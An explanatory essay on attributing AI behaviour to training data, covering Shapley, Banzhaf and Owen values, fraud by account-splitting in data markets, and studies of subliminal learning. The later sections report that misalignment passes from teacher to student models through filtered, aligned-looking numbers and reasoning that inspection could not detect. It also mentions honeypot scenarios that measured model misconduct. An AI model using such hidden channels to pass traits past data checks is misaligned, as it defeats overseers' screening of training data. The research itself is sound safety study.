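Martin and Haufe (2026) argue in *cc-Shapley* that causal Shapley values can mislead even when the causal graph is correct. Their example is a model that predicts diabetes from a blood glucose reading and the carbohydrates in the patient's breakfast. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise glucose, so for a given reading, diabetes is less likely if the patient ate a bigger breakfast, which offers another explanation. Causal Shapley values gave carbohydrates a negative score, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes. Intrinsic contributions gave neither input any credit, since neither causes the disease.

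Martin and Haufe propose intervening on the other inputs but only observing the input being scored. Breakfast then scores zero and glucose keeps its credit. However, the scores generally no longer add up to the total, so they are unsuitable for dividing a payment. The method also requires a known causal graph.

A negative score for breakfast is a fair description of the model, which lowers its estimate when breakfast is larger and glucose is the same, but it is an error to read the score as a fact about diabetes. Training data usually avoid this problem because the examples come before the trained model's behaviour and affect it, and the utilities come from actual training runs.

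A developer who relied on logs instead of experiments could make a similar error. Suppose a filter keeps an example when either the human draft or the model's rewriting is very good. The weak drafts that survive will tend to have had excellent rewriting, so a simple comparison of the surviving examples could make good drafts look useless.

In pipelines with several rounds, a model's behaviour can also influence which data is added later. Reflection's team added prompts to Beam's training data because those prompts had made an earlier version of the model misbehave. The topics with the most safety data might therefore be those on which the model behaves worst, and a developer who only compared the amount of data with behaviour on each topic might conclude that the data did harm. Repeating that round of training without the new prompts would show whether it did.

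## The view that an example and its rewrites should be scored as one unit

A developer who has no record of how B was made, and can't rerun the model that made it, could score A and B as one unit instead of dividing the credit between them. The unit gets credit for the 45 refusals that the two examples add together. The developer only needs to know that the two texts are versions of the same thing, not which came first or what the model would have written without A.

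### From examples to clusters

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, turn this idea into a procedure for markets in training data.

1. Link any two units that appear to be copies or variants of each other. The evidence might be matching files, similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent an item's content) or a shared source in the records.
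2. Put units that are connected by any chain of links into one cluster.
3. Choose a representative for each cluster, which stands in for it whenever the developer trains a model to measure a utility.
4. Calculate a semivalue with the clusters as units, then divide each cluster's score among the people who supplied its members.

Contributor $i$ therefore receives

$$p_i=\sum_k a_{i,k}\,\varphi_k(\bar v)$$

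where $\bar v$ is the utility measured with representatives, $\varphi_k(\bar v)$ is the semivalue of cluster $k$, and $a_{i,k}$ is $i$'s share of that cluster. The shares of each cluster add up to 1.

The choice of representative matters because ten copies of an example can influence a model more than one copy, even if they all belong to the same cluster. The developer can keep one copy, a fixed number of variants, or only the recorded original. The developer can also keep every text but reduce its weight in training, so that a large cluster has no more total weight than a small one.

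### Why splitting a dataset can pay

Burnat and Davidson worry mainly about fraud. Suppose two providers own datasets that are useless separately but together produce a gain of 1, like the two halves of a set of translations. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the first provider opens another account and splits its data between its two accounts so that the gain requires all three parts, whichever part arrives last gets the credit, and each is last in a third of the orders. The first provider's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the training data haven't changed.

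This example proves that no rule can both always pay the exact Shapley values of the submitted accounts and guarantee that providers never gain by splitting. A rule that pays the exact values must pay the first provider 1/2 before the split and 2/3 after it.

The conflict remains even without symmetry. *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks* (van den Brink, 2012) shows that no rule satisfies efficiency, the null-player axiom and collusion neutrality together. Collusion neutrality means that two players' total payoff stays the same when they agree to act as one. The paper also shows that any efficient, collusion-neutral and linear rule must divide the total by weights fixed in advance, so the datasets' shares of the credit would not depend on what they contributed.

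The size of the incentive depends on the semivalue. In the two-provider example, a provider who splits the data among $k$ accounts gets $k/(k+1)$ under the Shapley value and $k/2^k$ under the Banzhaf value.

| Accounts used by the first provider | Total Shapley value | Total raw Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

If the gain requires all $n$ providers, one that splits into $k$ accounts multiplies its Shapley payment by $nk/(n+k-1)$, which approaches $k$ as $n$ grows. Banzhaf scores seem to remove this incentive only if they are left raw, and raw scores don't add up to the total gain. If the developer rescales them to pay out the whole gain, every account in this example gets an equal share, as under the Shapley value, and splitting pays again. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) reports the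 same pattern for votes that must be unanimous, where merging is disadvantageous under both the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices.

### The simulated data market

Burnat and Davidson tested their method on DataMarket-Gym, a benchmark they built. In the main test, eight providers each had 60 artificial examples, and the utility was the accuracy of a simple classifier. One provider then tried to earn more by dividing its data among three accounts or by spreading exact or slightly altered copies across two. The manipulation gain is that provider's total payment after the attack divided by its honest payment, so 1 means that the attack achieved nothing. These are averages over 50 runs:

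| Attack | Shapley value of accounts | Clusters from similarity or source records | Clusters from known ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| data split among three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| exact copies | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| near-copies | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Clustering removed the profit from copying but did not address splitting, in which a provider divides different examples among accounts. No two of these accounts contain similar items, so only evidence about who owns them can link them.

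The researchers repeated the test with photographs from CIFAR-10 and news articles from AG News, using four providers with 50 examples each. Under ordinary Shapley scoring, near-copies gave a gain of 1.07 for the photographs and 1.72 for the articles. Both gains fell to 1.00 when the method was given the true owners. When it relied on similarity instead, the result depended on the threshold for linking two items. A threshold of 0.95 worked for photographs but failed for text, where the gain was 1.78. The same amount of noise left altered photographs almost perfectly similar to their originals, but reduced the similarity of typical altered articles to about 0.92.

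A suitable threshold can be predicted to some extent. Using only the embeddings and a simulation of how providers' data would link up, Burnat and Davidson estimated that thresholds of 0.78 or higher should work on STL-10, another image collection. In the test that followed, the gain was 1.70 at a threshold of 0.75 and 1.00 at 0.80 and above.

These "near-copies" were embeddings with random noise added, though, not model-rewritten articles. A model's rewrite can differ from its source much more, and in less predictable ways, so the text result is little evidence of whether similarity would detect one.

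### Wrong links

The researchers also started from the correct clusters and introduced errors. Without clustering, the gain from near-copies in this test was 1.71. Removing 40% of the correct links raised the gain from 0.96 to only 1.13. Falsely linking 5% of the unrelated pairs raised it to 1.20, and linking 40% of them raised it to 2.46, which is much worse than not clustering.

False links did so much damage because the method divided each cluster's credit equally among the accounts in it. If a cluster wrongly includes $g$ other accounts, a provider who uses $h$ accounts instead of one raises its share from $1/(g+1)$ to $h/(g+h)$. Dividing the credit according to the number of distinct examples each account supplied reduced the gain from 1.80 to 1.38 when 20% of links were false. But this requires a reliable way to decide who owns an example that several accounts submitted.

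Chains of links make the problem worse in safety data. Every answer in Anthropic's advice dataset descends from the same constitution, so counting a shared constitution as a link would put the whole dataset in one cluster and leave nothing to compare. Linking examples that share a scenario would be more useful, but a few similar scenarios could still join many families that have little in common.

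### A seed with a thousand variants

The number of variants can distort credit in safety data even when nobody cheats. Suppose two people independently write refusals, P and Q, with the same effects as A and B. Each produces 40 refusals alone and the two produce 45 together, so each has a Shapley value of 22.5. A model then writes 999 variants of P, each of which adds nothing if P or another variant is already present.

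| Rule | P's whole family | Each member, on average | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of 1,001 examples | 39.97 | 0.04 | 5.03 |
| Raw Banzhaf value of 1,001 examples | almost 0 | almost 0 | 5.00 |
| Shapley value of two clusters | 22.50 | 0.02 | 22.50 |

Under the Shapley value of single examples, P's family gains at Q's expense because some member nearly always arrives before Q. But each member's score is so small that a developer reading the list might think P's family was useless. The Banzhaf value credits the family with almost nothing, since a random coalition nearly always contains another member. Counting sources first would also leave P and Q with 22.5 each, but only if the developer knew which of the thousand texts was the original.

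*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that this pattern holds generally when copies are redundant and extra data bring diminishing returns. As someone adds more copies of their data, their total Shapley value keeps rising, with the largest increase from the first copy, while their total Banzhaf and leave-one-out values eventually approach zero.

Dilution also occurs in real language models. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, trained 1,000 copies of the small model GPT-Neo on random halves of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Most records were unique, but 500 belonged to families of five whose answers differed by a word or so. For each record, the researchers compared how well it was predicted by models that had trained on it and by models that hadn't. The average difference is the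 record's Banzhaf value if the utility is how well the model predicts that record.

Unique records received an average credit of 1.41, while records with near-duplicates received an average of 0.50 each. Yet the models reproduced the answers in the near-duplicate families far more closely, with an average similarity score of 0.36 compared with 0.07 for unique records, so each family as a whole had a larger effect.

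The pattern of influence can help to identify families. For a unique record, the most influential training record (usually the record itself) had about nine times the influence of the next, compared with 1.3 times for a record with near-duplicates. A developer could treat a low ratio as evidence that records are linked, although measuring ratios this way takes hundreds of training runs.

Adding up influence-function scores can lead to the opposite mistake. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that two near-duplicates can each look highly influential even though training on both has about the same effect as training on one, so the sum counts their overlap twice. The paper corrects this with a term for each pair of examples that estimates their joint effect on the behaviour of interest. A developer who clusters examples but then adds up their individual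 influence scores can still count the overlap twice.

Real variants also usually add something. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on facts about companies, with up to five paraphrases of each fact. Accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases and began to level off at about three. Kutasov and colleagues roughly tripled their set of model-written honeypot scenarios, from 29 million to 85 million tokens, and misconduct fell from about 3% to 1%. The added texts were new scenarios of the same kind rather than rewrites of one text, but a similarity threshold might well have linked some of them. Keeping all the texts at reduced weight would capture more of what such variety adds than keeping a single representative.

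The developer should also train the final model on the same representatives. Otherwise, the scores apply to a model trained on one version of P, while the model people use was trained on a thousand.

### Groups that cannot gain by dividing

In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) consider the common practice of treating each provider's dataset as one player. They prove that splitting a dataset raises its expected total score if the benefit of extra data falls quickly at first and more slowly later, as it often does in machine learning.

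They therefore add a faithfulness axiom, which requires that a group's score not depend on how other people divide their data. The only rule that satisfies both this axiom and group versions of Shapley's axioms is to calculate the Shapley value of every example and add up those in the group. Splitting data across more accounts doesn't change its total score, because the examples stay the same.

The researchers tested this on an image generator, Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on 30 logo images from each of four brands. When they split the Google and Sprite images into groups of 20 and 10, the usual group scores shifted so much credit towards those two brands that each got more than Vodafone even for generated Vodafone logos. Under the faithful rule, the brands' shares barely changed.

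The faithful rule does this by treating each example as a fixed unit, so the number of examples still matters. If the three parts in the translation case are three examples, the first provider gets 2/3 whether it uses one account or two. Likewise, P's family still gets 39.97. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that copying is still an open problem and suggest removing duplicates first.

Burnat and Davidson propose combining the two methods. A developer would first merge variants into clusters, then calculate each cluster's Shapley value and add up the values for each provider. Merging prevents people from profiting by copying examples, and adding up the values prevents them from profiting by opening extra accounts. The combination still depends on accurate links and needs a rule for dividing credit when a cluster has several owners.

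### Credit for a good rewrite

The most serious objection to scoring an example and its rewrites together is that it hides the value of a good rewrite. A developer who scored each conversation in Anthropic's advice data together with its earlier versions would learn that the conversations worked, but not that the final rewrite was essential. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found a similar problem within documents, where a single score can be unreliable if only a small part of the text influences the model.

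Supporters of merging can reply that a cluster's credit can still be divided among its members according to what each adds. The Owen value, a rule from game theory dating from 1977, does this. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes it in two steps: the first calculates a Shapley value for each cluster by treating the clusters as players in a game, and the second divides that value among the cluster's members. *Computing a Data Dividend* (2019) applies the rule to training examples contributed by several organisations.

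The Owen value averages over orders in which the members of each cluster arrive together. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) gives the formula for unit $i$ in cluster $k$:

$$\mathrm{Ow}_i=\sum_{R}\sum_{T}\frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!}\,\frac{|T|!\,(n_k-|T|-1)!}{n_k!}\,\bigl[v(U_R\cup T\cup\{i\})-v(U_R\cup T)\bigr]$$

There are $m$ clusters, and cluster $k$ has $n_k$ units. $R$ ranges over sets of other clusters, $U_R$ contains all their units, and $T$ ranges over sets of other units in $i$'s cluster.

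Take the earlier case of a clumsy refusal A and its polished rewrite B, and add an unrelated refusal, Q.

| Coalition | Refusals gained |
|---|---|
| A | 10 |
| B, or A and B | 45 |
| Q | 20 |
| A and Q | 25 |
| B and Q, or all three | 50 |

The cluster of A and B adds 45 refusals if it arrives before Q and 30 if it arrives after, so it scores 37.5 and Q scores 12.5. Within the cluster, A gets 3.75 and B gets 33.75, so merging has not hidden the improvement. If someone now adds an exact copy of B to the cluster, A's score falls to 2.5 but Q's stays at 12.5. Copying can still distort how credit is divided within the cluster, but it no longer takes credit from examples outside it.

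This reply works only if the representative includes both texts. If the developer represented the cluster by its earliest member, A, the cluster would score 7.5 and Q 17.5. Those scores add up to 25, half of what the real data achieved, and dividing the cluster's score afterwards could not recover B's contribution. Burnat and Davidson's tests divided clusters by counting accounts or examples, so they don't show how well a division based on contribution would work.

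Dividing every cluster this way would also take many more training runs. A developer could score whole families first and then examine only the few that matter most. If the ancestry records are reliable, the developer could instead use Lee and colleagues' Priority-Aware Shapley Value to keep originals and rewrites separate throughout.

Anthropic's final rewrites pose a further difficulty because the drafts they replaced never entered the training set. The Owen value therefore could not divide a cluster's credit between a rewrite and its draft. To credit the rewriting step, the developer would also have to train on the drafts, as Kutasov and colleagues did when they left that step out.

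## One fine-tuning mix scored under each rule

In this invented example, a developer fine-tunes a model on H, a set of refusals that people wrote, and S, another model's rewrites of H. The utility is the rise in refusal rate over the base model, in percentage points.

| Training data | Gain in refusal rate |
|---|---|
| neither set | 0 |
| H only | 40 |
| S only | 50 |
| H and S | 60 |

The rewrites beat the originals by 10 points, whereas A and B are equally good. The effects of the rewrites and originals also overlap, so the two sets together gain 30 points less than the 90 they would gain if their effects added up.

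### The calculations

Under leave-one-out, the gain falls from 60 to 50 without H and to 40 without S, so H scores 10 and S scores 20. These scores add up to only half of the gain because, when one set is deleted, the other makes up for part of the loss, and neither set is credited with that part.

The symmetric Shapley value averages over both orders. H adds 40 if it joins first and 10 if it joins after S, an average of 25. S adds 50 if it joins first and 20 if it joins after H, an average of 35.

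Source-first scoring uses only the order in which H joins before S. H scores 40 and S scores 20.

Suppose that S cannot exist without H. A coalition with S but not H then gains 0 instead of 50. H still adds 40 if it joins first, but it adds 60 if it joins second, because it also makes the rewrites possible. Its Shapley value is the average, 50. S adds 0 if it joins first and 20 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 10.

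The developer might instead run the rewriting model again without H and find that training on the resulting refusals gains 30. H then adds 40 or 30 and scores 35, while S adds 30 or 20 and scores 25.

These Shapley calculations differ only in the utility of S without H. If we call it $x$, then

$$\phi_H=\frac{40+(60-x)}{2}=50-\frac{x}{2},\qquad \phi_S=\frac{x+20}{2}=10+\frac{x}{2}$$

Zheng and colleagues gave this formula for a dataset and a label audit, with 40 for the data and 20 for the audit's improvement. Each extra point that S could achieve without H moves half a point of credit from H to S, even though the trained model stays the same.

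### Adding a useless paraphrase

A model now paraphrases S to make S′. Training on S′ has the same effect as training on S, and training on both is no better than training on one.

The symmetric Shapley value gives H a score of 20, its average contribution over all orders. H adds 40 in the third of orders where it comes first, and 10 in the rest, where it follows at least one set of rewrites. S and S′ are interchangeable, so each gets half of the remaining 40, which is also 20.

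The raw Banzhaf value averages marginal contributions over coalitions. H adds 40 to the empty coalition and 10 to each of the other three, an average of 17.5. S adds 50 to the empty coalition, 20 to H, and nothing to the two coalitions that contain S′, so its average is also 17.5. S′ gets the same value.

Together, the two sets of rewrites score 35, the same as S scored before the paraphrase existed. This follows from 2-efficiency, a form of collusion neutrality that Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) list in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*. But H's score has fallen from 25 to 17.5, and no other set gains the lost points. If the developer rescales the scores to distribute all 60 points, each set gets 20 and the rewrites' combined score rises to 40, as under the Shapley value.

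Source-first scoring still gives H 40. S and S′ share the 20 points that rewriting adds, so each scores 10.

If both sets of rewrites depend on H, then H adds 40 when it joins first and 60 otherwise. Adding the useless paraphrase therefore raises H's Shapley value from 50 to 53.3, and S and S′ get 3.3 each. With $k$ interchangeable sets of rewrites, H scores $60-20/(k+1)$ if they depend on it and $10+30/(k+1)$ if their text would still exist without it. With nine sets, H would score 58 in the first case and 13 in the second.

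Merging S and S′ into one unit prevents both changes. Under the symmetric Shapley value, H gets 25 and the pair gets 35, as before the paraphrase.

| Rule | H | S | H, after adding S′ | S, after adding S′ | S′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley, rewrites stay without H | 25 | 35 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Raw Banzhaf, rewrites stay without H | 25 | 35 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
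| Source first | 40 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley, rewrites need H | 50 | 10 | 53.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Shapley, rewrites regenerated without H | 35 | 25 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Shapley, S and S′ merged | 25 | 35 | 25 | 35 for the pair | – |

The row for regenerated rewrites assumes that S′ would still add nothing to S.

### Which removal, and which orders

Once the developer has settled on the units, two choices produce most of these differences. One is what happens to S when we imagine removing H, which determines $x$. The other is how much weight to give each order. If $p$ is the probability that H joins before S, then

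$$\phi_H=40p+(60-x)(1-p)$$

H's score under different combinations of the two choices is:

| If H is missing | S always joins first | Both orders equally | H always joins first |
|---|---|---|---|
| S keeps its text ($x=50$) | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| the model writes S without H ($x=30$) | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| S disappears ($x=0$) | 60 | 50 | 40 |

Game theorists separated the same two choices before Heskes and colleagues did, while studying organisations in which some players depend on others. *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies* (Algaba and van den Brink, 2019) compares two approaches. In a game with a permission structure, players can contribute only if their superiors are present, so a coalition is worth as much as its largest permitted part. S without H is then worth nothing, and the Shapley value gives H 50 and S 10. In a game under precedence constraints, the hierarchy instead restricts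 the order in which players arrive, so if H must come first, H gets 40 and S gets 20. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) also notes that the two resulting values differ fundamentally, both conceptually and numerically.

The same arrow can have opposite meanings in the two approaches. In the version of precedence constraints that Algaba and van den Brink describe, subordinates join before their superiors. A developer who drew H as the superior of S and applied that convention would count S first and give H 10 points instead of 40.

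The permission approach also guarantees that a source never scores less than something made directly from it, as long as adding data never lowers the utility. Source-first scoring does not guarantee this, and it gave the written safety policy in the earlier example no credit.

Much of the dispute about sources is about whether removing H is assumed to remove S too. Someone who says that H deserves more credit because S wouldn't exist without it is arguing for $x=0$. In that case, averaging over both orders gives H 50 points, while adding H first gives it only 40. Source-first scoring raises H's score only when $x$ is above 20, which is when the two sets overlap. At exactly 20, the order makes no difference.

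The choice of removal also affects H's score more than the choice of order does. With both orders weighted equally, H scores 25 if S keeps its text and 50 if S disappears. Source-first scoring raises the first score by 15 and lowers the second by 10.

Experiments can settle part of this disagreement. Training on the existing S gives 50, and running the rewriting model without H gives 30. But the developer cannot determine by experiment which of these to use, or whether to treat S as absent. The full mix gains 60 in all three versions. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) describes a more general form of this difficulty, in which reasonable choices of utility function can give individual examples very different scores even when they produce equivalent results on the full dataset.

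### Matching the rule to the decision

A developer who needs to drop a file from the current mix can use leave-one-out. Dropping H loses 10 points and dropping S loses 20, so the developer should drop H, even though H gets twice as much credit as S under source-first scoring.

With S′ in the mix, leave-one-out gives both sets of rewrites a score of zero, because removing either one alone loses nothing. Removing both would lose 20 points, so the developer should recalculate after each deletion. The symmetric Shapley value is less useful here because it gives each of the three sets 20 points, which doesn't show which to delete.

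Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that Data Shapley can do no better than random selection unless the utility has a suitable form. They prove that it selects optimally if each unit has a fixed quality and the utility depends only on the total quality and increases with it. The utility of the invented mix doesn't have this form. If it did, S′ would be a better addition to S than H, because S′ alone scores higher than H alone. But adding H to S gains 10 points, while adding S′ gains nothing.

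When a developer is deciding whether to commission human text, H's value depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. Commissioning H gained 30 points (60 minus 30) if the alternative was to train on the model's unaided refusals, and 60 if it was to train on neither set. Neither figure predicts the value of a second batch, which would join a mix that already gains 60. A better way to estimate that value would be to commission a small batch, have the model rewrite it, and train with and without the new material.

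To judge the rewriting step, the developer can keep H fixed and compare training with and without S. Rewriting adds 20 points, which is S's score under both leave-one-out and source-first scoring. But many pipelines, including Anthropic's, train on the rewrites in place of the drafts. The developer should then compare S alone with H alone, and by that comparison rewriting adds only 10 points.

Payments are harder because the scores should add up to the amount the developer is dividing. That rules out leave-one-out and raw Banzhaf scores, but H's score still ranges from 20 to 53.3 points under the remaining rules. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) concludes that naive use of leave-one-out and Shapley-based scores is unsuitable for fair compensation. It also warns that a buyer who controls the algorithm could adjust it to lower prices.

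In the invented mix, a developer who owns the rewrites and scores them as though they would survive without H owes H's authors 25 points' worth of payment. Each extra paraphrase lowers that amount, first to 20, then to 17.5 and 16, and eventually almost to 10. Burnat and Davidson note that this kind of manipulation stops being profitable once another account costs more than it brings in, but a model can produce a paraphrase for almost nothing.

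It would therefore make sense for the parties to agree on the units, the imagined removal and the order before calculating scores. Zheng and colleagues recommend something similar for units and dependencies, and still consider ordinary Data Shapley appropriate when no order is defensible. If the ancestry records are trustworthy, Burnat and Davidson suggest merging copies and then applying a rule that respects precedence, such as the Priority-Aware Shapley Value of Lee and colleagues. H would then get 40 points and its rewrites 20 in total, however many paraphrases the developer added. Burnat and Davidson did not test this combination.

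The parties could also agree on prices in advance, without reference to the model's performance, which *DValCards* suggests may be fairer and more consistent. The people who wrote H would know what they would earn, but the developer would pay the same for refusals that turned out to be useless.

### Crediting the rewriting model as well as its text

A developer may also want to credit M, the model that wrote S. If M had never run, there would be no rewrites, and the student would train on H alone. The gain would fall from 60 to 40, so M seems to be worth 20 points. Deleting S also leaves the student with H alone and causes the same 20-point drop, so S seems to be worth 20 as well. If the developer credits H with 40, S with 20 and M with 20, the scores add up to 80, although training gained only 60.

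Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Who's responsible?*, studied a similar problem: how to divide credit between data and learning algorithms. Data Shapley divides a model's whole performance among the training examples, which leaves nothing for the algorithm. Papers that introduce an algorithm often make the opposite mistake and credit it with the whole improvement over a baseline. Yona and colleagues treated the data and the algorithm as players in one game and divided a single total among them. The algorithm's score is its average advantage over a baseline algorithm across subsets of the data, so an algorithm identical to the baseline scores zero.

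We can apply their formula by treating M as the algorithm and no rewriting as the baseline. Without H, there is no training data in either case, so M has no advantage. With H, the gain is 60 with rewriting and 40 without it, so M's advantage is 20. M's average advantage is therefore 10, and H gets the other 50. H and S had these same scores when S could not exist without H. The 10 points can go to the model or to its output, but giving 10 to each would bring the total to 70 instead of 60.

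Listing H, M and S as separate units in one game keeps the total at 60. The last 20 points require all three, so the Shapley value gives each of them a third of those points. H gets 46.7, while M and S get 6.7 each. H loses 3.3 points only because the developer described one rewriting step as two units. The boundary-consistency axiom that Wang and colleagues use in Shapley Flow is meant to prevent this.

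Zheng and colleagues allow separate scores for a service and the data it produces only if the developer can define their effects without double counting. One way is to compare M with a replacement. Suppose training on H together with a cheaper model's rewrites would have gained 52 points. Any competent rewriting then adds 12 points to H's 40, and choosing M adds another 8. The developer can credit 12 points to the rewriting step and 8 to M's particular ability, and the two still add up to 20.

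Yona and colleagues also found that an average over subsets can disagree with a comparison on the full dataset. On three disease-prediction tasks, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a positive score relative to logistic regression, a simpler method, even though logistic regression had better overall test performance. A developer choosing a rewriting model for a fixed set of human refusals should therefore compare the candidates on that set, while a developer who expects to use the model on sets of many sizes has more reason to use the average.

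## How far the generating model, and not the text, carries the behaviour

Dividing credit between M and its rewrites assumes that the student changed because of the text of the rewrites. All four views make a similar assumption, since each tries to identify the data responsible for a behaviour. Subliminal learning is a hard case for them because a student model takes on a trait of its teacher by training on data unrelated to the trait.

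### Numbers from a model that loves owls

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt to tell a model that it loved owls. They asked this teacher model to continue lists of numbers and discarded any answer that was not a plain list in the required format. Then they fine-tuned the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. This student model became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) put the increase at 48 percentage points over the baseline.

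Misalignment spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from a misaligned teacher's lists, but students trained on the rest still became misaligned. So did students trained on the teacher's reasoning about mathematics problems, even though the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked aligned. Students of aligned teachers did not become misaligned. Neither manual inspection nor language models asked to classify the data could reliably detect the traits.

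The effect depended on a shared base model. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because both came from the same checkpoint. According to Nature Asia, the researchers caution in a later version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, that favourite animals and trees are simplistic traits and that further research is needed on how more complex traits might spread.

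Cloud and colleagues also prove that one small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher. The argument is short if the loss is the squared difference between their outputs. Let $\delta$ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output on some input with respect to its parameters. The teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about $J\delta$. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's parameters by $\Delta$, where

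$$\Delta\approx\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta,\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\approx\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The last quantity cannot be negative for any input, so the student never moves away from the teacher. The calculation uses the same $J$ for both models, so they must have the same starting parameters. It covers only a single step, but it suggests why training on lists of numbers can have the same effect as training on sentences about owls.

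### Paraphrases that carry the rewriter's preference

Safety pipelines train on rewritten text much more often than on random numbers. Gisler and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt telling it to love dolphins, then asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects as faithfully as possible. A second model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. Student models trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students trained on paraphrases from a teacher given no such prompt. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles but less than 4 for elephants, wolves and owls.

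The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins. Its students still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often.

In this result, the credit a source gets depends on what we assume would happen without it. Suppose the insulting sentences have no effect on their own, and removing them also removes the paraphrases. The Shapley value then gives the sentences and the rewriting step about 9 points each, so whoever wrote the insults gets half the credit for the student's preference for dolphins. Suppose instead that the teacher paraphrases unrelated sentences when the insults are missing. The gain is then 19.1 points without the insults and 18.1 with them, so the insults score −0.5 and the rewriting step 18.6, which seems much closer to the truth.

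### One direction inside the model

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how the numbers transmit a preference. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. Blank and colleagues calculated one for each teacher by comparing its activations $h$ on the same requests $x$ under two system prompts, one that gave it the trait and one that was neutral:

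$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[h(s_{\text{trait}},x)-h(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\bigr]$$

They calculated a student's vector in the same way, by comparing the student's activations before and after fine-tuning. The two vectors pointed in similar directions. The researchers then tested whether each vector was necessary and sufficient for the trait.

| Vector | Necessity: remove its effect | Sufficiency: use it alone |
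|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | a prompted teacher's numbers transmit almost nothing | a steered teacher's numbers transmit the trait without a prompt |
| Student's | the student loses more than half of the trait | the original model shows the trait without fine-tuning |

The steering vectors also helped predict which traits would spread. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, the success of steering correlated with the success of subliminal learning at 0.75. Steering could not make the model favour raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences reached a student. The explanation also fits the need for a shared base model, because different models represent the same concept in different directions.

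Removing the vector from the student left part of the effect, so a single vector does not explain all of it. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) disagree more directly in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They found that students imitate the vector when the teacher is steered, but not when it is prompted. Blank and colleagues' main experiments used prompted teachers, so the two findings are hard to reconcile. Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, which increased transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. They take this as evidence that features of the weights with no meaning play a crucial part.

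### When the effect appears

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and learns a small correction:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction $BA$ can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students at many ranks on 10,000 number lists. Transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks, peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. They conclude that LoRA causes the effect.

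In these experiments, the transfer of the teacher's preference also depended heavily on the system prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned wolves after training at rank 32 on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves.

| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
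| none | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

A developer who trained with the ChatGPT prompt could therefore credit the numbers with nearly all of the wolf answers or none of them, depending on which prompt they used for testing.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026) dispute the claim about LoRA. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate at every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transmitted the trait best. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly. LoRA therefore reduces the amount of data needed, but the effect can occur without it.

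The amount of data may also explain part of a dispute over optimisers. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent did not transmit traits, but Feng and colleagues report that Nief and colleagues found it worked about as well as a variant of Adam. When Feng and colleagues tested plain gradient descent, it transmitted traits with 100,000 different lists but not with 10,000 lists repeated 30 times. That could explain why Blank and colleagues saw no transmission with 10,000 lists, but not why Nief and colleagues did see it.

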